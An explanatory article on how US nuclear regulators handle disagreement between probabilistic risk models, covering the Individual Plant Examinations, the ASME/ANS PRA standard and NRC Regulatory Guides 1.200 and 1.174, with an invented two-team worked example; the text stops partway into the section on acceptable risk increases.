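# How nuclear regulators deal with disagreement between risk models: standards, peer review and independent models

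## What is a nuclear risk model, and why do two teams get different answers?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways an accident could happen at a nuclear plant and estimating how often each would occur. Engineers outside the United States mostly call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates US reactors, and its licensees, the companies licensed to operate them, both rely on PRA. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, in its *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006), describes PRA as a way of answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

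Engineers use a model because severe accidents are so rare that the history of any one reactor gives almost no direct estimate of their rate. Pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough for plants to keep statistics on them. In a PRA, analysts estimate the frequency of a severe accident by combining the frequencies of more common events such as these, and the estimate depends heavily on how they combine them.

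The NRC published the first large application, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Critics attacked its methods and said it presented its results as more realistic than they were. The NRC made little use of the technique until the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). After the accident, two official investigations urged the NRC to use it more. Analysts completed at least 18 more PRAs between 1975 and 1983. A full study of one plant could cost several million dollars and take two years.

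### From initiating event to core damage frequency

The analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe, a loss of electricity from the grid or a flood inside the building. They assign each event a frequency per reactor-year and draw an event tree for it, a branching diagram of what has to work afterwards. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a critical study for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reproduces the tree for a small pipe break in a boiling water reactor (BWR), which makes its steam in the reactor vessel. The tree branches first on whether the reactor shuts down, then on whether the high-pressure injection system can replace the water escaping through the break. If it cannot, the crew or an automatic system must lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can take over. Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage.

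To draw the branches, the analysts must first set a success criterion, which is the minimum equipment and time needed to prevent core damage in a given accident. For example, they must decide whether the core needs one pump or two, and how many minutes the crew has to act. They normally base the criterion on separate calculations of how the reactor heats up.

A fault tree then supplies the probability at each branch. Analysts work backwards from the failure of a whole system to the events that could cause it, such as a pump failing to start, a valve sticking, equipment being out of service for maintenance, or an operator missing a step. Many safety systems depend on the same cooling water and electrical supplies, so a single fault can appear in several trees. Software combines the trees and reduces them to cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures that together cause core damage, but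 would not if any one of them were removed.

The numbers come from the plant's own records, from pooled industry data and, for the actions of operators, from human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of a PRA that estimates how often people fail at a needed action. The frequency of a cut set is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the failures in it, and the sum over all cut sets is the core damage frequency:

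CDF ≈ Σ (initiating-event frequency × product of the failure probabilities in the cut set)

The sum is slightly too high because two cut sets can occur at once, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. A CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year means one core-damage accident, on average, in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

Engineers call the analysis up to this point a Level 1 PRA. In Level 2, they study how the containment building might fail after the core is damaged. From this they estimate a second number, the large early release frequency (LERF), which is how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby could be protected. Level 3 adds weather, population and health effects. Lochbaum counted only a handful of American plants with a Level 3 study, and objected that the studies for the rest estimated probabilities but not risk.

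### An invented example: two diesels, two teams

A hypothetical plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year. It has two emergency diesel generators. Either one is enough, and each has a 0.03 probability of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 0.2 probability that power is not restored in time. In that case, one last operator action can still prevent core damage.

Team A treats the diesels as independent and gives the last action a failure probability of 0.1. Team B adds a 0.0015 probability of common-cause failure, in which several redundant components fail from a shared cause, such as bad fuel or a maintenance error repeated on both diesels. It also estimates that the operators would fail half the time.

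| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power, per year | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Both diesels fail | 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 | 0.0009 + 0.0015 = 0.0024 |
| Power not restored in time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Last operator action fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Core damage frequency, per year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Team A expects one such accident in about 1.9 million years and Team B one in about 140,000. The spread, the ratio between the two estimates, is 13. The teams differ by a factor of 2.7 on the common-cause term and a factor of 5 on the operator action, and the spread is larger than either because the terms multiply.

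Neither team has made a mistake that a checker could point to. Team B's figure of 0.0015 implies that one diesel failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both machines. Team A might reply that the plant has tested its diesels together every month for twenty years and never seen this happen. But even if Team B were right, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in those 240 tests, so the record is only weak evidence against Team B's figure. For the operator action, there may be no record at all. Team A points to the written procedure and the training, while Team B points to the darkness, the dead instruments and the limited time.

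Two teams could also get the same total while disagreeing about both the common-cause failure and the operators. If a third team accepted Team B's common-cause failure but gave the operators a failure probability of 0.0375, its total would be 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, the same as Team A's.

### The Individual Plant Examinations

Teams A and B modelled the same plant, but the real PRAs that the NRC compared were of different plants. In November 1988 the NRC had asked every licensee for an Individual Plant Examination (IPE), a search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. According to the NRC (1996), the objectives included understanding the most likely accident sequences and gaining a more quantitative understanding of the probability of core damage. All the licensees chose to respond with a PRA. Camp, Dingman and colleagues describe the resulting 75 submittals in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor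 Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. The submittals covered 108 reactor units and were limited to accidents that start inside the plant at full power.

The NRC published its comparison in draft in November 1996 as *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NUREG-1560). The total CDFs of most BWRs fell within one order of magnitude, with a few outliers, including a two-unit plant considerably below all the others. Pressurised water reactors (PWRs), which make steam in separate steam generators, had higher CDFs on average, though the two ranges overlapped considerably. Camp and colleagues add that PWRs generally differed more within a design family than between families.

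The oldest group of BWRs, six units covered by five studies, shows how much a total can leave out. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Oldest BWRs: accident class | Lowest CDF per reactor-year | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents in the study | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 12 |
| Loss of all AC power (station blackout) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 |
| Failure to shut down the chain reaction | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
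| Loss of long-term heat removal | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 |
| Pipe break or other loss of coolant | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 130 |

The NRC attributed the variability to plant design, modelling assumptions, and the data values analysts chose, including human-error probabilities. The two rows of the table with the widest ranges have different explanations.

Loss of coolant dominated at one plant, Big Rock Point in Michigan, largely for physical reasons. Its emergency cooling system had to switch from injecting fresh water to recirculating spilled water, and if that switch failed, the crew would eventually have to stop the injection to avoid overstressing the containment. The other plants had several ways of getting water into the core. Big Rock Point was better off in a blackout, because it could keep its own turbine running to supply the house loads after losing the grid. The programme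 was looking for differences like these, and most of them, across the whole fleet, were in support systems such as cooling water, electrical power and ventilation. For example, Millstone 1 in Connecticut had one diesel generator and one gas turbine instead of two diesels. This removed the shared causes of failure that worried Team B, but the gas turbine was less reliable than a diesel, and the calculated CDF went up.

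Loss of heat removal dominated at Dresden 2 and 3 in Illinois, where it made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. The explanation in NUREG-1560 is that the Dresden analysts gave only limited credit to systems, such as sprays in the pressure-suppression chamber, that analysts elsewhere counted on. Here the difference lies in the model. The NRC's comparison is full of similar cases:

- Leaking pump seals can defeat the isolation condenser, the device that cools these older reactors without pumps. Only one licensee in the group modelled such leaks explicitly; the others dismissed them or did not address them.
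- During a failure to shut down, operators of many BWRs must block an automatic system that would lower the reactor's pressure. Some licensees left that action out or gave failure a very low probability. Others counted failure as core damage only in combination with a second fault, and others again as core damage outright.
- Licensees allowed operators anything from one minute to 45 minutes to start injecting boron, the backup means of stopping the chain reaction.
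- The studies did not share a definition of core damage. Lochbaum quotes the NRC's finding that some licensees defined it by the water level in the vessel and others by the temperature or oxidation of the fuel cladding.

None of these is a difference in hardware, although a licensee may have had a good plant-specific reason for its choice.

The third source of disagreement is differing judgement about the same evidence. Camp and colleagues compared BWR licensees' estimates of the probability that a crew would fail to lower the pressure after an ordinary disturbance. Even in the middle of the range, the values differed by a factor of about 30 to 100. Differences in circumstances and available time explained much of this spread, but some of the low values had no clear reason, and the lowest followed directly from the HRA method the licensee had used. Earthquake risk is a clearer example. In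 *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*, Callan (1997), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports that licensees used rival sets of earthquake-frequency curves, from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, and that this made seismic CDFs hard to compare across plants. However, the main contributors to seismic risk ranked much the same whichever curves an analyst used.

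### Separating the plant from the team

The IPE results do not show how much of the spread in CDFs comes from the hardware and how much from the analysts, because only one team studied each plant. One way to separate the two is to have several teams analyze the same plant, as European benchmark exercises did in the 1980s, with widely scattered results. Another is to compare nearly identical plants.

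Lochbaum compared plants that share a design. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built to one standardised Westinghouse design, and both have a Room 3101 full of electrical equipment. In the Callaway study, a pipe break that floods this room was the most probable route to core damage. The Wolf Creek analysts estimated that the same flood was ten times less likely to damage the core. The two studies' estimates for a small loss-of-coolant accident differed by a factor of 20. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee share a design and an owner, yet the first calculation for Watts Bar gave a core damage frequency about 13 times that of Sequoyah, a ratio that fell to two after recalculation.

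Lochbaum's comparisons call for some caution, because he chose the pairs to support his argument and plants built to the same design can come to differ in procedures, testing and later modifications. At Indian Point, the total for Unit 3 was 27 per cent above that for Unit 2, which is close agreement by the standards of this field. The Watts Bar gap is harder to attribute to real differences between the plants, because a recalculation removed most of it.

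He went too far in concluding that such studies give no meaningful insight even into which risks matter most within a plant, on the grounds that a change of assumptions could reorder the list. Analysts of all the BWR groups generally found the same three kinds of accident at the top, and PRAs had also revealed real defects. GAO describes a utility that learned from its PRA that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, and quickly corrected the problem. A model can be good at finding such weaknesses even if it can't reliably estimate the total risk to two digits, or even to the right order of magnitude.

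Later NRC terms help classify these disagreements. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in events, such as when a diesel fails, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what analysts do not know. It divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In the invented example, doubt about the exact value of 0.0015 would be parameter uncertainty, and doubt about how to represent shared causes would be model uncertainty. If Team A computed an error band from its failure rates alone, the band would not account for the common-cause term the team left out.

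Completeness concerns what the models leave out, and teams that leave out the same things may still agree. Lochbaum quotes a January 1999 Commission briefing at which Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, conceded that risk assessments did not deal with design errors and called this a recognised weakness. NRC staff had counted 3,540 reported design errors between 1985 and 1994. If every team leaves these errors out, every CDF is too low, but the spread between teams' results does not widen. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, advised caution with any CDF below 10⁻⁵ because of events not considered. Camp and colleagues warn that "consistency does not necessarily imply validity" in estimates of human error, because analysts who all assume, without checking, that their plant is "average" will get similar numbers.

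### Why the spread became a regulatory problem

Differences in how licensees did their PRAs mattered little as long as each used its own to look for weak points in its plant. In 1985 GAO advised that numerical risk estimates should not be the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions, and the NRC agreed. But in August 1995, more than a year before the draft comparison appeared, the Commission issued a policy statement calling for wider use of PRA in all NRC regulation, as far as current methods and data could support it. PRA was to complement the existing rules and defence in depth, the practice of providing several independent layers of protection.

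According to the Inspector General's report, the statement also called for using PRA to help remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements and to support proposals for new ones. Evaluations were to be as realistic as practicable, with the supporting data open to public review. The Commission's safety goals were to inform judgements on new generic requirements, taking uncertainty into account.

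Removing conservatism means that a licensee can use a calculation to ask the NRC for relief. The calculation is usually of the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF), which is how much a plant change or a discovered fault raises the CDF. Suppose the invented plant wants to test its diesels less often, and both teams accept that each machine's failure probability would rise from 0.03 to 0.04. Team A calculates a ΔCDF of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Team B, still attributing one failure in twenty to a shared cause, gets 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the limit fell between those figures, the change would pass on Team A's model and fail on Team B's.

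Licensees also had an incentive to leave out ways a plant could fail. Callan's paper lists the follow-up work that the NRC planned after the IPEs, which included a closer look at plants with accident sequences above 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, to see whether they needed modifications. A licensee was more likely to cross that line if its analysts had included more ways to fail. For fires, earthquakes and other external events, the same paper describes the methods as so simplified and so varied that comparing CDFs between plants was "not particularly meaningful."

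Lochbaum wanted the NRC to stop relaxing requirements until licensees had corrected the faults in their studies. The agency carried on, but in its 1998 guidance on risk-informed changes, which he quotes, it acknowledged that it had neither developed a formal standard for a PRA nor endorsed one from industry. NRC staff had already met the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in June 1997, when the society was assembling a committee from the agency, the national laboratories, universities and industry to write a standard.

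## What does the ASME/ANS standard require, and what does it leave open?

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first PRA standard in 2002, five years after that meeting. Since 2008 it has published the standard jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The standard lists what a PRA must contain and what its analysts must do. It sets no limit on core damage frequency, so a PRA can meet the standard even if the frequency it calculates is high.

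The societies sell the standard, but a public NRC staff report, *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program* (Tschiltz, 2005), quotes about forty of its requirements in full. The staff had graded the PRAs of five plants against the 2002 text and its 2003 addenda, and they quoted the requirements that had caused trouble. The wording discussed below comes from that version unless a later edition is named.

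### From technical elements to capability categories

The standard arranges its requirements in a hierarchy, which *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022 with Focus on Fire PRA* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) describes. Each part of the standard covers one group of hazards, such as internal events, fires or earthquakes. A part is divided into technical elements, which correspond roughly to the stages of building a PRA. Each element has a few high-level requirements, and each of those has supporting requirements that a reviewer can check one at a time. For example, QU-A2 is the second supporting requirement under high-level requirement A of the quantification element.

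The 2002 standard had nine technical elements. The table gives one supporting requirement, in paraphrase, for eight of them.

| Technical element | Example of a supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | IE-A10: include events that affect several reactors on one site, such as a loss of grid power to two units that share systems |
| Accident sequences | AS-B3: identify physical conditions created by the accident, such as heat, humidity or debris, that could disable equipment |
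| Success criteria | SC-A4: specify what each safety function needs in each group of initiating events, and which systems can provide it |
| Systems | SY-A8: draw the boundary of a component in the same place in the model as in the failure data |
| Human reliability | HR-A3: identify work practices that could disable redundant equipment together, such as one crew calibrating all of it with the same instrument |
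| Data | DA-C10: count only completed tests and real demands as successes |
| Quantification | QU-D4: review a sample of the minor cut sets to confirm that they make physical sense |
| LERF | LE-C2: include feasible operator actions after core damage has begun |

The ninth element was internal flooding, which covers events like the pipe break in Callaway's Room 3101. It has its own part in the newest edition. Separate sections deal with peer review and with configuration control, the procedures for keeping a PRA up to date as the plant changes.

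A PRA meets a supporting requirement at one of several levels, called capability categories. The 2002 standard had three, from Category I, which accepts generic or simplified analysis, to Category III, which is the most detailed and plant-specific. Many requirements are the same for all three. A PRA gets no overall grade. It may reach Category III for its data but only Category I for its treatment of uncertainty.

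### Two requirements in detail

AS-A9 and QU-A2 both become more demanding from one category to the next, but in different ways.

| | AS-A9: how the accident unfolds | QU-A2: the total CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Category I | Generic calculations, such as a vendor's for a class of similar plants | A point estimate |
| Category II | Realistic calculations from similar plants | A mean that takes account of shared uncertainty |
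| Category III | Realistic calculations for the plant itself | A mean calculated by carrying the uncertainty of every input through the model |

AS-A9 concerns thermal-hydraulic analysis, the calculation of how heat, water and steam move through a plant during an accident. Analysts use it to estimate the timing, temperatures and pressures that determine whether safety equipment will still work. The timing also affects how long the crew has to act.

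The category depends on how realistic the calculation is and how closely it fits the plant. A requirement like AS-A9 makes analysts support numbers such as the time allowed for injecting boron with a calculation, which would expose the least defensible values. But AS-A9 does not specify a computer code or the assumptions that go into it, so two teams could both reach Category III with different codes and different answers. At Category II, the analyst also has to decide which other plants count as similar.

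Even the grading left room for judgement. Most of the five PRAs that NRC staff examined mixed generic and plant-specific calculations, and Tschiltz reports that this led to differences in scoring.

For QU-A2, the categories differ in whether analysts calculate a point estimate or a mean. Analysts make a point estimate by giving each failure probability a single value and multiplying. They find a mean by describing each probability with a distribution and averaging the core damage frequency (CDF) over all the distributions. The two results often agree, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, but they differ when the same uncertain number enters a cut set twice.

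The two diesels of the invented plant are such a case. Both take their failure probability, *q*, from the same data. If the data understate *q*, they understate it for both machines. Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it raises the mean:

mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*

Suppose that *q* has a mean of 0.03 and a lognormal distribution (a common skewed curve) whose 95th percentile is three times its median. The probability that both diesels fail is about 0.0014 instead of 0.0009. Team A's CDF rises from 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, although the team's view of the plant has not changed. If the 95th percentile were five times the median, the CDF would be 2.6 times the point estimate.

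At Category II, an analyst may estimate the mean with any method that accounts for this correlation. At Category III, the analyst must propagate the distributions through the whole model, usually by running it thousands of times with randomly sampled inputs. The NRC's reviewers had some trouble interpreting the difference between the categories, and only one of the five licensees had done the full propagation. Tschiltz notes that the next addendum changed and clarified QU-A2.

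Even at Category III, QU-A2 would not make Team A add the common-cause event it left out. Other requirements have to do that.

### What the standard removes and what it permits

Many of the differences among the Individual Plant Examinations arose because some analysts left things out, and a checklist works well against omissions. IE-A10 and AS-B3 address missing scope by naming kinds of event and physical effect that an analyst might overlook. HR-A3 and its companion HR-B2 address missing dependencies. HR-B2 forbids analysts to drop any maintenance or calibration activity that could affect several redundant trains of equipment at once, however unlikely an error seems.

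The standard also requires analysts to document every assumption they made in developing the accident sequences, along with its basis and its effect on the results (AS-C4). A licensee could still dismiss leaks from pump seals, as some did in the Individual Plant Examinations, but it would have to give a reason that a reviewer could dispute.

The standard allows analysts to leave out minor contributors, within numerical limits. Many requirements in the 2022 edition share the same rule, which Jung and colleagues reproduce. An analyst may drop an item that contributes less than 1 per cent of the total for its group, or less than 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year to CDF and 10⁻⁹ to LERF. In either case, the dropped items together must not exceed 5 per cent of the group total. The limits are the same for everyone, but analysts compare them with their own estimates, so a team that badly underestimates a scenario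 can discard it and still comply.

The standard is much less strict about methods. Tschiltz says it "specifies what should be done, but not how to do it." For example, under DA-D5, the requirement on common-cause failure, analysts at Category I may use the beta-factor approach, in which a single fraction represents the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. For significant events at Category II, they may choose among four models: alpha factor, basic parameter, multiple Greek letter and binomial failure rate. They may also use a different model if they can show that it has been peer reviewed or verified.

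SC-C3, one of the requirements on success criteria, explicitly allows for disagreement between experts. It applies where analysts could take several approaches, experts have not agreed on which is right, and the choice adds substantially to the uncertainty. The analyst may choose any of these approaches but must document why.

The standard can nevertheless rule out a method indirectly. From Category II upwards, HR-D3 requires analysts making a detailed estimate of a human error probability to take account of the quality of written procedures and the layout of instruments and controls. The NRC reviewers concluded that ASEP, a simplified method of human reliability analysis, cannot assess these factors, while the older and more laborious THERP can assess some of them. In their view, a licensee that used ASEP could not claim Category II. HR-D3 names neither method, so an analyst would have to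 know what each can do to see that one of them is unsuitable.

### Could both teams comply?

Team A's original model would not meet the standard, and the team would have to add a common-cause term for its diesels. DA-A1 includes common-cause failures among the events for which a PRA typically needs probabilities, and DA-D5 assumes that the model contains them.

It would then have to choose a model and a value. With only two machines, the choice of model matters little, because the beta-factor, alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models each reduce to one unknown fraction. The value matters more. Team B assumes that 5 per cent of diesel failures disable both machines, while Team A might cite its clean test record to defend 1 per cent.

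| Point estimates | Team A | Team B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 |
| Team A adds a 1 per cent common-cause fraction | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Team A adopts Team B's 5 per cent | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |

The remaining factor of 5 in the last row comes entirely from the last operator action, which Team A gives a failure probability of 0.1 and Team B gives 0.5. HR-G6 requires each team to compare its human error probabilities with each other and check that they are reasonable given the scenario and the plant's history, procedures and practices. Team A can show that 0.1 is consistent with its other values, and Team B can do the same for 0.5, without either having to compare its value with the other team's.

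SC-B5, which covers the calculations behind the success criteria, requires analysts to check that the results are reasonable. Its examples of such checks include comparing the results with those for similar plants or from other computer codes, but analysts may use any other check appropriate to the analysis, so the comparison is optional.

Both teams could therefore comply and still differ by a factor of five or ten, but they would have to be more open about the reasons. QU-E2 requires analysts to identify the key sources of model uncertainty. QU-E4, at Category II, requires them to vary their key assumptions one at a time and in logical combinations, and its examples include human error and common-cause probabilities. If Team A combined a 5 per cent common-cause fraction with a 0.5 chance of operator failure, it would get Team B's answer of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. A regulator reading Team A's report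 would then know that defensible assumptions gave a CDF ten times higher than its main estimate.

This depends on Team A trying those values, and QU-E4 does not specify how far an analyst must vary an assumption. QU-E4 was also among the requirements that plants met least often. Only one of the five pilot licensees met it, and only at Category I.

### The editions from 2002 to 2024

The 2002 standard covered only accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power, and left out fires. ANS issued its own standards for external hazards in 2003 and for internal fires in 2007. According to the foreword of ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the two societies combined the three documents in 2008 and revised the result with Addendum (a) in 2009 and Addendum (b) in 2013. They published an alternative set of earthquake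 requirements in 2017. A substantially rewritten edition replaced all of these in 2022.

ASME and ANS issued the current edition, as of 2026, on 15 March 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024) describes the changes from the previous edition as minimal editing and corrected references, apart from two expanded requirements on human reliability. The standard applies to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and include all the plants discussed so far. For other designs, ASME and ANS have a separate standard, which the NRC has endorsed for trial use.

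In 2022, the committee reduced the number of capability categories from three to two by removing Category III. It reasoned that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter most to risk. The committee did not discourage anyone from going further, but it saw no need to codify more in a standard of minimum requirements. The change removed the most demanding versions of AS-A9 and QU-A2. A team no longer gets a higher grade for running its own thermal-hydraulic calculations when realistic ones from a similar plant would be enough.

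US regulation has not kept pace with these changes. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, endorses the 2009 addendum with exceptions and clarifications. NRC staff began reviewing a newer edition for endorsement in fiscal year 2023. They have since written NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395*, an early version of a fourth revision that had not gone through management or legal review. NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed the third revision as the latest when it was updated in August 2025. A licensee that relies on the endorsed edition therefore still works with three categories.

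The 2022 rewrite also gave analysts more freedom over method. The committee moved references to particular methods out of the supporting requirements and into notes, which present each method as one way to comply. It also merged detailed requirements into general ones. Jung and colleagues found that nine fire requirements on selecting and locating electrical cables had become one, with much of the detail condensed into the phrase "by using a structured and systematic process." Fire requirements fell from 169 to 139, although the total number of requirements in the standard rose.

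In return, the new edition requires analysts to identify and document the sources of model uncertainty in nearly every element of a fire PRA. The previous edition dealt with uncertainty in a short, separate element.

### Requirements or a prescribed method?

The ASME/ANS standard lets analysts choose their common-cause model, human reliability method and computer code. If it prescribed them, two teams would have fewer ways to differ, and a regulator could compare their results more easily.

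One argument for leaving methods open is that plants differ, most of all in their support systems. Analysts need some freedom to represent these differences, and a method designed for a typical plant might miss a weakness specific to an unusual one.

A standard that required a specific method would also have to be revised whenever a better one appeared, and the nuclear committee took nine years to get from Addendum (b) to the 2022 edition. That edition has a new section on judging whether a newly developed method is technically adequate, which would be of little use if the standard allowed only one method.

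One argument for leaving the method open is that teams could agree on a prescribed value that is wrong. Suppose the standard had fixed the common-cause fraction for diesels at 1 per cent. Teams A and B would have agreed on that term, but the rate at which diesels actually fail together would not have changed. If the true fraction were 5 per cent, every plant's PRA would have understated it, and comparing the teams' results would not have revealed the error. Leaving the method open also leaves responsibility with the analyst. ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015), a companion standard issued for trial use, states that users are responsible for all the technical assumptions in their models.

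However, some of the spread comes from the choice of method rather than the plant, as with the lowest human error probabilities in the Individual Plant Examinations. A standard that permits several methods preserves such differences. A licensee seeking relief from a requirement could even choose whichever acceptable method gave the smaller increase in risk. Having to justify the choice and test alternatives offers some protection, but only if someone checks the justification and the tests.

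General wording also causes problems. When one licensee in the NRC's pilot programme applied the official definition of a key source of uncertainty literally, its list included modelling details that experts would normally have left out and lacked some that they would have expected. Tschiltz found a similar problem with the fault trees that analysts use to estimate how often a support system, such as cooling water, fails and starts an accident. A knowledgeable engineer could build one from the standard's requirements, but the requirements gave little assurance that two engineers would build consistent ones. The NRC staff wanted further guidance on this, with fully worked examples.

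Whether a standard should prescribe a method depends on why the permitted methods disagree. Some ways of defining component boundaries or calculating with correlated uncertainties are wrong, so requiring a correct one does little harm. But there is too little evidence to show which method best predicts how a crew will behave in a darkened control room, so prescribing one would make the estimates agree without making them more reliable.

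As a compromise, the industry uses separate guidance that describes methods in detail, but analysts can depart from it. The NRC has published a handbook on estimating failure rates and a guide to good practice in human reliability analysis. For fires, the agency and the Electric Power Research Institute wrote a joint two-volume manual in 2005. Jung and colleagues match its chapters to each of the ten elements of the current fire requirements and list later guidance that supplements it for most of them. An analyst who follows all this guidance has relatively few choices of method left, though the standard itself would allow many more.

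## How does the US regulator decide that a risk model is good enough to use?

A licensee whose PRA meets the ASME/ANS standard still has to show the NRC that the agency can rely on it. It normally does so by following Regulatory Guide 1.200, which describes one approach NRC staff will accept. Regulatory guides are not binding, so a licensee may use another approach if it can justify that choice. However, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, says that other approaches may lead to a wider review or a lower priority.

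Regulatory Guide 1.200 covers the quality of the model, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers how large an increase in risk the NRC will accept. Two models that disagree can both satisfy Regulatory Guide 1.200, so the NRC mostly has to deal with the disagreement when it makes the decision.

### The steps in Regulatory Guide 1.200

NRC staff call a licensee's general model of its plant the base PRA, and analysts derive the results for a particular request from it. The staff first specify which risk measures, operating states and hazards an acceptable base PRA should cover, and which stages of analysis it should include. The model must be detailed enough to capture how systems and operators depend on each other. It must also represent the plant as it actually exists and runs, which analysts confirm partly by walking through the buildings.

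The Individual Plant Examinations did not all define core damage the same way, and this part of the guide narrows that difference. The staff define core damage as uncovering and heating of the core to the point where they expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to affect public health if that material escaped. The definition doesn't specify a temperature or water level, so analysts still have to choose one.

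A licensee can show that its PRA fits this description by using the ASME/ANS standard, but to follow the guide it must also apply the NRC's amendments. The NRC staff compared the standard's requirements with their own position and listed their exceptions and clarifications in an appendix. For each exception, they describe the problem and propose a solution.

Peer reviewers from the industry then judge whether the PRA meets the amended standard. The NRC endorses a review procedure written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. If a licensee has followed the procedure, NRC staff do not review the base PRA in depth. They concentrate on its key assumptions and on weaknesses that the peer reviewers reported and that matter for the request.

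Finally, the licensee documents why the PRA is good enough for the decision. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a request to keep a diesel generator out of service longer may need only part of the model, while sorting all of a plant's equipment by safety significance may need all of it. For most applications, the staff expect Capability Category II to be enough.

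Regulatory Guide 1.200 says that a PRA's content needs to be "complete, correct, and accurate", but the NRC staff mainly ask for evidence that the PRA conforms to standards. Teams A and B could both supply that evidence once Team A had added the missing common-cause term, so the NRC could accept either model even though their results would still differ.

NRC staff may examine the details more closely than usual when a case involves a new reactor design, an unusual request or a novel method.

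### From "technical adequacy" to "acceptability"

NRC staff described the minimum content of an acceptable probabilistic risk assessment in July 2000, before the first ASME standard appeared. In February 2004 they issued the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use, and they then tested it at five plants. Its title was *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results*.

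Licensees were already asking the NRC for decisions based on PRA, but some standards, such as the one for fires, did not exist yet. In July 2004 the staff proposed a "phased approach" to PRA quality. They would define the quality needed for each type of application and write the missing guidance. Until the guidance was ready, the NRC would continue to make decisions with the methods available.

In October 2004 the Commission added the condition that if the risk from a hazard or operating mode would affect a decision, and the staff had endorsed a standard for it, the licensee should assess that risk with a PRA that met the standard. Each new endorsement therefore raised the NRC's expectations, but only for decisions that the added analysis could affect.

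The first revision (January 2007) and the second (March 2009) kept the original title. The second came only a month after ASME and ANS issued the addendum it endorsed.

In the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the staff replaced the terms "PRA quality" and "technical adequacy" with "PRA acceptability", and they did the same in Regulatory Guide 1.200 in December 2020. In a footnote, they treat the terms as synonyms, refer to a differing professional opinion (the NRC's formal channel for dissent by its own employees), and tie "acceptability" to the outcome of their review of a given application. This is a more modest claim than "adequacy" might suggest, since a PRA could be acceptable for one decision and not for another. The new wording did not make the test stricter, and the staff barely changed their endorsement of the 2009 addendum.

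The NRC revised Regulatory Guide 1.200 in 2020 mainly to address new methods. Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020), in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing*, told the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the 2009 standard neither defined newly developed methods nor set requirements for them. This gap had slowed reviews of fire-protection applications, and the staff had lost confidence that peer reviewers could judge such methods adequately.

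The gap mattered most for a programme in which licensees use their PRAs to work out how long equipment may stay out of service. The staff had added a condition to those licences requiring NRC approval before any change to methods outside agreed limits. In the 2020 revision, they endorsed 27 requirements (6 high-level and 21 supporting) that an association of reactor owners had written for the peer review of new methods. Without such requirements, a licensee could get a lower risk estimate from a new method that no one had properly checked.

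### Which increases in risk will the NRC accept?

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a licensee wants to change the design or operating conditions on which the NRC based its licence. The change must meet five principles. It must comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, be consistent with defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and cause no more than a small increase in risk. The licensee must also monitor the effects of the change.

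The NRC judges the size of the increase by combining the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) with the plant's total CDF.

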